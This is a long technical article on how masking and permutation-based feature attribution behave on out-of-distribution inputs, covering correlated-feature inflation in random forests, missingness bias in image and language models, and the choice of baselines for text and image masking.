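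Work from 2026 continues to measure fit in this way. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's outputs over all 2^n masked versions of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar match and concludes that most interactions are close to zero. The original text is only one of the 2^n versions. With ten features, only 11 of the 1,024 versions hide one feature or none.

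How much masking distorts a measured interaction depends on which interaction score is used. For two words in a 100-word text, the scores differ in how many of the other 98 words are visible when the interaction is measured.

| Score for a pair | Other words visible |
|---|---|
| Inclusion-exclusion score m(S) | 0 |
| Fourier coefficient | About 49 |
| Shapley interaction index | Every number from 0 to 98, equally weighted |
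| Same formula with all other words visible | 98 |

Random masks are appropriate if the analyst wants to study the masked states themselves. Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads, a type of internal component, to remove from a language model. They switched off random sets of heads, fitted a function to the resulting accuracy on history questions, and used it to choose which heads to keep. The selected models did better on new questions than models chosen with a method that ignores interactions. The goal was a model with missing heads, so the fit should describe how such models behave.

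In another of their applications, the features are training images. Each mask selects half of a 50,000-image dataset, and the output comes from a model trained on that half. The model receives an intact test image, so the mask creates no off-distribution input. The interactions show which training images duplicate each other and which are useful mainly in combination.

If the question is about an intact text, an analyst can measure interactions with inputs that stay close to it, still masked but missing at most two words. For a text of 100 words, computing the last score in the table for every pair takes 5,051 model runs: one on the original, 100 with one word hidden and 4,950 with two hidden. ProxySPEX uses about as many runs for a text of that length in its largest setting.

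Testing pairs of features can miss interactions among three or more. If three sentences each contain the answer to a question, the output may change only when all three are hidden. Random masks that keep 95% of the features rarely do this. 10,000 such masks would hide a particular pair together about 25 times, but a particular group of three only about once.

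## What models do on inputs unlike their training data

Training doesn't correct a model's output on a masked input that is far from every training example, because that output doesn't affect the training loss. The model still returns a number, which depends on how that type of model extrapolates. A linear regression continues in a straight line, while a decision tree returns the average outcome of a group of training examples. A neural network's output can also depend on random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

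The change from tested to untested inputs can be gradual. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared language models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix those chance details, and found that the models came to agree on frequent words faster and more reliably than on rare ones. Even rare words occur in the training data, whereas many masked inputs resemble nothing in it.

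### A simulation with a known answer

Hooker and Mentch, whom Zhou joined for the 2021 version of the paper, tested permutation importance on data for which they knew the right answer. They generated outcomes from a linear rule with ten features:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon.$$

Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise ε had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent except for x1 and x2, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. The researchers used 2,000 examples to train a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 units, and a linear regression. They then shuffled each column in turn, ranked the features from 1 (least important) to 10, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

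All ten features have the same spread, so the ranks should follow the coefficients. The first five features should share an average rank of 6, with x9 at 9 and x10 at 10. When all the features were independent, the three models agreed on this order. With the correlation at 0.9, the linear regression kept this order, but the forest and the neural network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient.

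In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4. As the dataset grew, the inflation disappeared at low correlations but only shrank at high ones, where the average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 examples.

A theorem in the same paper explains why the linear regression was exempt. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of feature j is

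$$\mathbb{E}[VI_j] = 2N\,s_j^2\,\beta_j^2,$$

where N is the number of rows, s_j² is the variance of the feature's column and β_j is its fitted coefficient. Giving a row another row's value of feature j changes the prediction by the coefficient times the difference between the two values, whatever the other features are. The average squared difference between two random values in a column is twice the column's variance. Correlations with other columns never enter the formula. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, and notes that other researchers have seen inflated scores for correlated features in random forests.

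Linear regressions that multiply features together can also give distorted explanations on unrealistic inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms to Boston house prices, and it predicted new prices better than a neural network or a random forest. But when they shuffled the column for the share of land zoned for large lots, its importance came out at about 220, although the total variance of the prices is 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the importance fell to 0.72.

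Neural networks do not always predict badly on such inputs either. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software and found inflated scores only for the forest. Their network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had recovered the linear rule almost exactly and apparently continued it into regions without training data. In Hooker and Mentch's experiments, the main problem with networks was inconsistency. When they trained 100 networks on data from a simpler rule, the networks' predictions differed more from one another the farther the inputs were from the data.

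### How a forest fills an empty corner

Each tree in a random forest divides the space of inputs into rectangles through a series of splits, such as "is x1 below 0.5?". The tree predicts the average outcome of the training examples in the rectangle that contains the input.

Hooker and Mentch demonstrate the problem with data generated by the rule y = x1 + noise. A second feature, x2, has no effect on y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The 200 training examples lie along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1) of a square, and the other two corners are nearly empty. A split on x2 there separates low outcomes from high ones almost as well as a split on x1. Because the training algorithm limits each split to a random selection of features, many splits use x2.

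These splits do little harm on real examples. But suppose that shuffling the x2 column moves an example from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The correct prediction is still 0.1. The new point lies in an empty corner, so any rectangle that contains it must extend far enough to include some training examples. In some trees it extends down to those at the bottom left, and the prediction is about 0.1. In others it extends across to those at the top right, and the prediction is about 0.9. If the trees divide evenly, the forest predicts 0.5, and permutation importance attributes the change of 0.4 to x2.

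Hooker and Mentch mapped the average predictions of 100 such forests. The lines of equal prediction were vertical near the data, as they should be when only x1 matters, but became diagonal toward the empty corners. Adding more trees to a forest would not fix this, because every tree has the same gap in its data.

This mechanism explains only part of the ten-feature result. In that example, x1 and x2 both have a coefficient of 1, so together they should contribute 0.2 at (0.1, 0.1), 1.8 at (0.9, 0.9) and 1.0 at (0.1, 0.9). If half the trees return 0.2 at (0.1, 0.9) and half return 1.8, the errors cancel and the forest's average is correct. The errors don't cancel in versions of permutation importance that score each tree separately. When permuting x2 moves a point from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the mean squared change in a tree's prediction would be 1.28, twice the correct 0.64.

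Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that extrapolation does not fully explain why both features gained importance, and they suggest a second cause. Two features that rise and fall together form a strong joint signal, so the trees split on them more often. The forest then follows their effects more closely near the edges of the data, where forests tend to understate effects. This part of the inflation comes from how the forest fits real examples, so handling inputs unlike the training data better would not remove it.

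### Two quantities under one name

Permutation importance can also change with correlation when the model makes no errors at all. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that with squared loss and a perfect predictor f, the importance of feature j is

$$\nu_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl(f(X) - f(X'_j, X_{-j})\bigr)^2\bigr],$$

where X′_j is the replacement value and X_{−j} stands for the other features. Ordinary, unrestricted shuffling draws X′_j independently of the other features, and ν_j is then twice a total index computed with independent draws. Restricted shuffling draws X′_j from its distribution given the other features. In that case ν_j is twice the classical total index, the variance that remains when all the other features are known. (Both indices are in units of variance here.)

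In the ten-feature simulation, unrestricted shuffling gives x1 an importance of 0.167 under the true rule, whatever its correlation with x2. With restricted shuffling and a correlation of 0.9, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate an importance of only 0.033, lower than the 0.044 for x7, whose coefficient is half as large. Both values for x1 are computed from the true rule, so neither contains extrapolation error. The unrestricted score measures how much the output changes when x1 alone changes, and the restricted score measures what x1 adds once its near-duplicate x2 is known.

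The choice of standard affects what counts as an error in these experiments. Hooker and Mentch compare ranks with the coefficients, which suits unrestricted shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the restricted values as the ground truth. By their standard, the linear regression's unrestricted scores for x1 and x2 are about five times too high, even though that model is almost perfect everywhere. The forest's scores indicate a fault in the forest only to the extent that they exceed 0.167.

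Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, split the unrestricted quantity into three parts. They consider forests that converge to the true function as the data grow and assume every region of the input space contains data, so extrapolation does not affect the limit. The first part is the classical total index. The second is the total index the feature would have if it were independent of the others. The third measures how far shuffling shifts the function's average output for given values of the other features. This third part is zero when the features are independent, but Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it otherwise.

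The table works out the importance of x1 for two functions of standardized Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9.

| | f = x1 | f = x1x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical total index | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Total index under independence | 1 | 1 |
| Shift in the average output | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| Unrestricted importance (sum of the three) | 2 | 3.62 |
| Restricted importance | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With independent features, the importance would be 2 for both functions. For f = x1x2, correlation raises it to 3.62, and two-thirds of that has no clear interpretation. Interactions can therefore inflate the scores of correlated features even if every prediction is correct.

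Borgonovo and colleagues identify their unrestricted index with decorrelated LOCO, a measure from Verdinelli and Wasserman's *Feature Importance* (2023). The two agree for additive functions, apart from a scale factor, but not in general. Verdinelli and Wasserman make the feature independent of the others in both terms of the comparison, whereas shuffling compares an independent draw with a real example. For f = x1x2, their measure is 1, while the index of Borgonovo and colleagues is half of 3.62, or 1.81. Verdinelli and Wasserman call removing the effect of correlation a "Faustian bargain", partly because the corrected measure can be badly biased where data are scarce.

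Even the choice of software can change the quantity being estimated. Bénard and colleagues found three definitions of permutation importance in popular random-forest packages. One averages the trees' predictions on shuffled inputs before calculating the error, and its limit omits the second part in the table. For f = x1x2, it would converge to 2.62 instead of 3.62.

### Is the output a fact about the model?

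A defender of masking can still argue that the forest really does return 0.5 at (0.1, 0.9), so a score that reflects this output is accurate. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) take this objection seriously in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If an analyst hides a word and the model's confidence falls, hiding the word certainly caused the fall. Saying that the model would have responded differently had it trained on masked texts does not answer the objection, because it would then have been a different model.

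Hase and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information from what people think they are getting. People expect an attribution to reflect how the model learned to treat a feature as evidence. If the training data did not determine the output at the masked input, the attribution also reflects the random seed and the developer's design choices, which readers have no reason to expect.

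One example is a BERT language model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Hiding the only word leaves just the mask token, so each word's attribution is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask. BERT learned to fill in masks during its original training, but no training example gave a lone mask a sentiment label. Suppose the model rates "fine" as 60% likely to be positive and the mask as 50%, so "fine" scores +10 points. A second model, trained with a different random seed, might give the same output as the first for every word in the dictionary but rate the mask as 90%. "Fine" would then score −30 points and look like evidence of negative sentiment.

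In this example, the ranking of the words would stay the same, because changing the output for the mask shifts every score by the same amount. In longer texts, the ranking can change, because hiding different words produces different masked inputs, and the model's errors on those inputs may differ.

There is good evidence that the random seed used in training can greatly affect a model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT with different random seeds to predict whether one sentence follows from another. On examples like the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on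 these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies.

However, those answers also reflected what each copy had learned. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well used syntax, while the ones that failed used a strategy close to ignoring word order. The seed influenced which rule each copy learned, and the unfamiliar sentences revealed that rule when the ordinary test could not. This makes it harder to separate what a model learned from what its seed contributed, as Hase and colleagues do.

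Seeds also affect explanations that involve no masking. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models per task and kept a group with equivalent accuracy. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output for an intact text back through the network's layers. When every text contained either "John" or "James" and the name determined the class, the explanations were nearly identical across models. They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For texts in that class, one model's explanation typically had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average of the others.

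*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also reports that retraining a model with a new seed changed importance scores much more than rerunning the explanation method did. Dependence on the seed is therefore not enough to disqualify a score, because we would also have to reject many explanations based on real inputs.

A better reason for distrust is that ordinary training can't settle disagreements between models about masked inputs. If two models classify a real review differently, its label shows which one is right, and training on more reviews like it may lead them to the same prediction. A review with half its words blanked out has no label, and training on more intact reviews may not make the models agree on it.

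Hase and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained on masked as well as intact texts. Training on masked texts lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they used random search to look for the words whose removal would lower a model's confidence the most. Hiding those words lowered confidence by 56 points in the ordinary models but by only 32 in the models trained on masks. This suggests that much of the larger drop came from unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't prove it, because the two sets of models may also process intact texts differently. The study did not measure how much attributions vary with the seed.

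Their claim about readers' expectations is plausible but untested, and it depends on how the analyst describes the score. The description "the change in confidence when a mask token replaces this word" is accurate for any model, but it becomes misleading when the analyst shortens it to "the importance of this word".

### Predictable outputs can still mislead

Neural networks' outputs on unfamiliar inputs are often fairly predictable. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move toward a constant. The constant was often close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data.

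One proposed mechanism is that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, so the constant terms that each layer adds have more influence on the output. In a trained network, these constants add up to roughly the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

If masking also moves predictions toward the class frequencies, the output would be sensible for an input with every feature hidden, because nothing is known about it. With only some features hidden, though, the prediction could be wrong. A scan whose tumor is still visible should keep its label, but the prediction would drift toward the average as black squares accumulate. A patch's score would then partly reflect how much stranger the image becomes without it. Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied changes such as noise, rotation and drawings in place of photographs, but not masks. They also found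 exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the model, and they say they cannot yet predict when the pattern will hold.

### When unfamiliar inputs are the right thing to study

Analysts sometimes need to know how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, for example when it will have to process them in use. In the lending example from Chen, Janizek and colleagues, a rejected applicant may change one item and apply again. The lender's model will then score the new application, however unusual the combination, and that score may decide whether she gets the loan. Only inputs that an applicant could actually submit matter here, so the model's output for a retired child, for example, is irrelevant.

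Researchers can also use unfamiliar inputs to find out which of several rules a model has learned, as they did with BERT and the swapped sentences. That test worked because the sentences were ordinary English with a correct answer, and were designed so that a model relying on syntax would answer differently from one ignoring word order. Randomly masked inputs are usually neither ordinary inputs with a correct answer nor designed to distinguish between rules the model might have learned.

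Developers may also want to control what a model does on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues set up a task with ten image classes in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier. Its predictions moved toward the average rewards, which are −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the best answer in its training data.

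An output that is useful for judging a model can still be useless for explaining one of its predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues used SHAP to explain the Boston regression's prediction of about $6,000 for a house worth $8,800. For one of the altered inputs in the calculation, the regression predicted a price of minus one million dollars. Anyone planning to use the regression on unusual houses should know about that prediction. But it also helped give the property-tax rate a score of 448, or $448,000, which explains nothing about a valuation of $6,000.

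## Baselines and masks in images and text

In a table of data, an analyst can replace a hidden value with another value from the same column. Images and text have no such obvious substitute. An image model usually needs a color at every pixel, so the analyst has to fill a hidden patch with something, and a text model processes a blank in a sentence as part of its input. Every replacement rule therefore involves an assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent.

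### What goes in the gap

Some masking rules change a model's internal representation of the input instead of the input itself. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention layers then pass information between positions in the text. An analyst can replace the tokens, replace the embeddings, or block the attention.

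| What the analyst does | What "absent" means | What the gap can still convey |
|---|---|---|
| Paints the patch black, gray or another fixed color | This area has one flat color | The outline of the mask, or a dark object |
| Uses the average color of the dataset | This area is typical | A flat square, which is rare in photographs |
| Uses random colors or random pixels | This area has no content | A texture like static |
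| Blurs the patch | The fine detail is unknown | Large shapes and colors |
| Sets the embedding to zero | This position has no signal | A vector that matches no word |
| Uses the average embedding | This is an average word | A vector that matches no word |
| Inserts a mask, padding or end-of-sequence token | The word is unknown, or the text is empty or over | Whatever the model learned about that token |
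| Deletes the word | Nobody wrote the word | A new text, perhaps with a new meaning |
| Blocks attention to the token, or drops an image patch | The model cannot read this position | A gap in the numbering of positions |
| Copies content from another example | This could be anything in the data | A mismatch with its surroundings |
| Uses content from a generative model | This is whatever fits the rest | The hidden content, if the generator guesses it |

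Masking with a fixed color can't measure the importance of features that already have that color. If a patch is already black, blacking it out changes nothing, so occlusion gives it a score of zero however much the model relies on it. For example, a black cat on a white sofa could seem less important than the sofa.

Random noise avoids this problem, but it rarely looks like part of a photograph. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) give the noise the same average and spread of pixel values as the image it covers, but the noise still lacks the similarity between neighboring pixels that photographs usually have. Because they train their classifier on masked images, it adapts to the noise in a way that an ordinary classifier would not.

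Blurring removes too little information, but researchers still use it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of models that process both images and text, blurs the masked parts of an image and replaces masked words with padding tokens that normally fill unused space after a text.

Deleting a word often leaves ordinary text, but it can change the meaning. Deleting "not" from the review "not bad" leaves "bad", which means the opposite. The model then rates a different review instead of rating the original with its first word unknown. A mask token comes closer to "unknown", provided that the model has learned to treat it that way.

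BERT was trained on inputs containing mask tokens, but most current language models were trained only to predict the next token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* rejects zero and average values because they can add artificial information, but asserts that replacing "green" with a mask token in "He is a green hand" adds no off-distribution artifact. That assumption needs testing for any model trained without mask tokens. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces all the prompt tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token. This token does appear in training, but it marks the end of a text, so a row of them in the middle of a prompt is an unusual input.

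Blocking attention to a token hides it without a substitute. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) stops every position from attending to the hidden token, so the attention layers cannot use it from then on. This works only if the block starts early enough, because once other positions have taken in information from a token, traces of it stay in their representations.

*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) shows how much it can matter whether a word is hidden before or after the text is encoded, in a model that predicts sentiment from speech, video and text. The researchers hid the most influential word in each utterance in two ways, by deleting it and encoding the shortened text, and by encoding the full text and then masking the word's position. Over 728 comparisons, the two methods agreed moderately on the change in sentiment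 intensity and only weakly on the change in class probabilities. Traces of the masked word left in the encoded text explain only part of the disagreement, because deleting a word also shifts the position of every later word.

Filling a masked region with content from another example amounts to an interventional draw, while filling it with a generative model approximates a conditional one. If the mask covers one ear of a dog, a good generator paints an ear back in, so the prediction hardly changes and the ear gets little credit. That is correct for a conditional score, since the ear is predictable from the rest of the dog, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses ears.

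An explanation method can also leave the prompt unchanged and change the calculation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's next-token probabilities to compare how likely the response is given the whole prompt with how likely it is without the information from one prompt token.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

The term "missingness bias" comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). They compared two image classifiers of similar size on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into 16 × 16-pixel squares and treats each square as a token. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens,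 so the researchers could leave some out. The remaining tokens kept their original position labels.

The researchers removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. When they removed a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S still spread its predictions roughly evenly over the classes, as it had for intact images.

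ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. ViT-S kept the label "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug". A photograph covered in black squares does look a bit like a crossword, so an analyst who interprets ResNet-50's lost confidence in "flatworm" as the importance of the hidden patches is partly measuring this resemblance.

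ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, so lost information cannot be the main cause. They also measured how closely the new labels were related in meaning to the old ones. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the old ones, while those of ViT-S were still related.

Changing the color did not help, whether the replacement was the average color of the dataset, one random color per image, or a random color for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and people could still roughly tell what a fully blurred image showed. Larger patches also caused less bias, perhaps because a few big squares look less like a puzzle.

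The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it can't show which one reduces the bias. The paper's appendix reports an experiment that blacks out patches for both networks. ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced its bias further. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the type of network, and choosing a better mask for a convolutional network can't provide that part.

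### Eight colors, 28 comparisons

Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects LIME's explanations. They used eight baseline colors, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each image they computed one explanation per color, each from 1,000 masked versions of the image. They then compared the sets of highest-scoring patches for each of the 28 pairs of colors.

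They measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 20 patches that share 10 have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. Two sets of 20 chosen at random from an image's 196 patches would share about two, for a similarity of about 0.05.

For ResNet-50, explanations that used different baseline colors agreed only slightly more than random ones. Two analysts explaining the same prediction, one with a blue baseline and the other with a yellow one, would usually have highlighted different parts of the picture, and nothing about the model or the photograph favors either color.

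Some of this disagreement could be sampling noise, since 1,000 masks is not many for 196 patches. Repeating the test with the same color and new masks would show how much of it is noise.

For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the eight explanations agree perfectly, but only because there is no color to vary. Dropping tokens removes an arbitrary choice. The agreement doesn't show that the explanation is correct, since a method that always highlighted the top left corner would be just as consistent.

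### Measuring missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues turned the drift toward certain classes into a number. They compare how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs with how often it does so on masked ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If p_c is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs, it can be written as

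$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 intact scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy". After masking, it labels 20 "tumor" and 80 "healthy". The bias is

$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} = -0.18 + 0.38 \approx 0.19.$$

If the shares did not change, the bias would be zero. (KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping p and q would give 0.22.)

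The measure can miss errors that cancel. If masking changed 30 scans from "tumor" to "healthy" and another 30 from "healthy" to "tumor", the shares would stay at 50–50 and the bias would be zero, even though 60 labels had changed.

It can also count sensible behavior as bias. Suppose 60% of the scans show a tumor and the mask covers everything. The best guess for every masked scan is "tumor", so a perfect classifier would predict "tumor" for 100% of the scans instead of 60%, and its bias would be ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting the top class would avoid this problem, because a classifier that correctly gave every fully masked scan a 60% chance of a tumor would have a bias of zero.

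In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that the alterations used in explanations also systematically make a model's probabilities unreliable. Probabilities are reliable when they match the model's accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Since most attributions are differences between probabilities, the scores can be wrong even if the predicted class never changes.

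### Medical images, questions and tables

Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B for multiple-choice questions, and XGBoost, a boosted decision tree model, for tables. Their standard masks were black patches for images, the made-up string "UNKWORDS" for words, and the column average for tables. They varied the share of hidden features from none to fifteen-sixteenths for images and to nine-tenths for text and tables.

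The experiments on images and text also used a second mask, which was the average color for images and deletion for words. A third version used the model's own method of ignoring an input, which was an edited attention mask for the transformers and built-in handling of missing values for XGBoost. The table gives the bias averaged over all the shares.

| Data | Standard mask | Average color or deletion | Model ignores the feature |
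|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| PhysioNet patient records | 0.117 | – | 0.081 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | – | 0.213 |
| Fetal heart-rate records | 0.106 | – | 0.285 |

With two balanced classes, the formula above gives a bias of 0.10 when the predictions shift from 50–50 to about 72–28, and 0.19 when they shift to 80–20. The standard masks therefore caused substantial shifts in all eight datasets. The averages also understate the bias under heavy masking, because they include intact inputs, where the bias is zero by definition. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias correlated strongly with the share of features hidden.

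The information lost through masking explains little of the bias for images and tables. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on masked inputs, the bias in those six datasets was below 0.03, even though masking removed just as much information as before.

No mask was best on every dataset. The average color nearly halved the bias on chest X-rays but more than doubled it on breast tissue. The attention mask, which resembles Jain and colleagues' dropped tokens, slightly reduced the bias on two image datasets and slightly increased it on brain scans. So Jain and colleagues' advice to use a vision transformer and drop the tokens does not reliably remove the bias outside ImageNet. One difference from ImageNet is that Sridhar and colleagues' classifiers choose between a handful of diagnoses, none of which looks like a grid of black squares.

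XGBoost's results are a reason for caution about built-in support for missing values. Each split in its trees has a default branch for examples that lack the feature. If few or no training examples lacked it, the data had little influence on which branch became the default, yet masking sends many examples down that branch. This may be why the bias doubled on the breast cancer records and nearly tripled on the heart-rate records.

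The brain-scan classifier chooses between three types of tumor and no tumor. In the example at the start of this article, black squares over irrelevant patches changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy". Many of these scans already contain black areas where there is no tissue, so the classifier may treat a black square as empty space rather than missing information. LIME also gave more weight to patches near the border of the scan, where a tumor is unlikely, before the researchers corrected the model's outputs with their calibration method, MCal.

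### Is it safer to delete text or replace it?

In 2021, Hase and colleagues made an early systematic comparison of rules for hiding tokens in text. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset) and to judge the sentiment of sentences from movie reviews (SST-2), using ten random seeds for each combination of model and task. Then they hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Since every rule hid the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy between the rules to how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the model.

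One study tested five rules for masking text: blocking attention, inserting mask tokens, deleting tokens, setting embeddings to zero, and averaging predictions over words proposed by a language model. Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens worked best. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, it did so by up to 2.4 points for BERT and 4.7 for RoBERTa. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on SST-2.

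Filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model did worst, often scoring more than 10 points below the best rule. This is surprising, because averaging over realistic completions is the ideal procedure for a conditional value function. The generator is probably the cause. When 80% of a sentence is missing, a model like BERT has to make up most of it, and the classifier then responds to the made-up text. A current language model would produce better completions, so this part of the ranking may be out of date.

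The success of mask tokens may not carry over to newer models either, since BERT and RoBERTa were trained on them. For newer models, the evidence favors blocking attention. In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the classes are the answer options, so a bias means that the model picks some options more often when words are missing. Blocking attention reduced this bias from 0.161 to 0.027 on MedQA, but only from 0.189 to 0.140 on MedMCQA. Deleting the words produced about as much bias as "UNKWORDS" on MedQA and more on MedMCQA.

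The results don't show that deletion is generally safer than replacement. Deletion avoids strange tokens, but it shortens the text, shifts the remaining words and can leave broken sentences. These problems presumably get worse as more words are deleted, since a sentence usually stays grammatical without one adjective but becomes a list of words when nine out of ten are gone.

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a bad replacement can do when it stands in for a whole passage. They gave language models a question and 15 sources from a long document, mostly text passages with some images. They hid one source and calculated how much less likely the model's original answer became. Only about 19% of the sources contained the evidence for the answer, so hiding a random one should usually make little difference.

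When Yan and colleagues replaced a random passage with blank tokens, the log-probability of the answer fell by 0.03 nats per token, so the probability of each token fell by about 3% on average. When they instead replaced every token in the passage with the same average embedding, the drop was 1.70 nats, and the probability of each token fell by more than 80%. It made no difference which passage they hid. Using blank tokens to hide the source that their own method ranked most important lowered the log-probability for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by only 0.31 nats, less than a fifth of the drop that the average embedding caused on an irrelevant passage. They conclude that a test with the average embedding measures the damage done by the replacement, not the role of the passage.

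For sound and video, average embeddings and empty content (silence or black frames) gave similar results. Hiding the most important fifth of an audio clip lowered the log-probability of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answer by 0.069 more than hiding a random fifth when silence replaced the hidden audio, and by 0.078 more when average embeddings did. This is weaker evidence that both replacements are harmless than it may seem, because each figure is a difference between two masked inputs, so any damage common to both inputs cancels out.

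Subtracting the effect of a random mask of the same size is an easy way to remove the part of the damage that does not depend on which features the analyst hides. It doesn't help when the damage depends on the content, as when deleting "not" turns "not bad" into "bad".

### A black image or no image

Models that accept both images and text also work without an image, so an analyst can test masking directly by comparing the output for a masked image with the output when no image is given.

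*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of hiding the whole image from Qwen3-VL-4B, using 100 yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. For each, it reports the KL divergence between the model's answers with text alone and its answers with the hidden image. The table also gives the average of the paper's own score for how much an answer depends on the wording of the question instead of the image. A positive score means that the model leans toward the answer it would give without the image.

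| How the image was hidden | Distance from text-only answers | Average score, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention | 0.37 | +0.18 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.15 |
| Mask embedding | 1.45 | +0.03 |
| Black | 2.72 | −0.15 |
| Blur | 3.14 | +0.14 |
| Gray | 3.27 | −0.03 |

If the model is split 50–50 between yes and no when given only the text, a distance of 0.37 corresponds to a shift to about 86–14, and a distance of 3.27 to near certainty. Even blocking attention does not fully reproduce a missing image.

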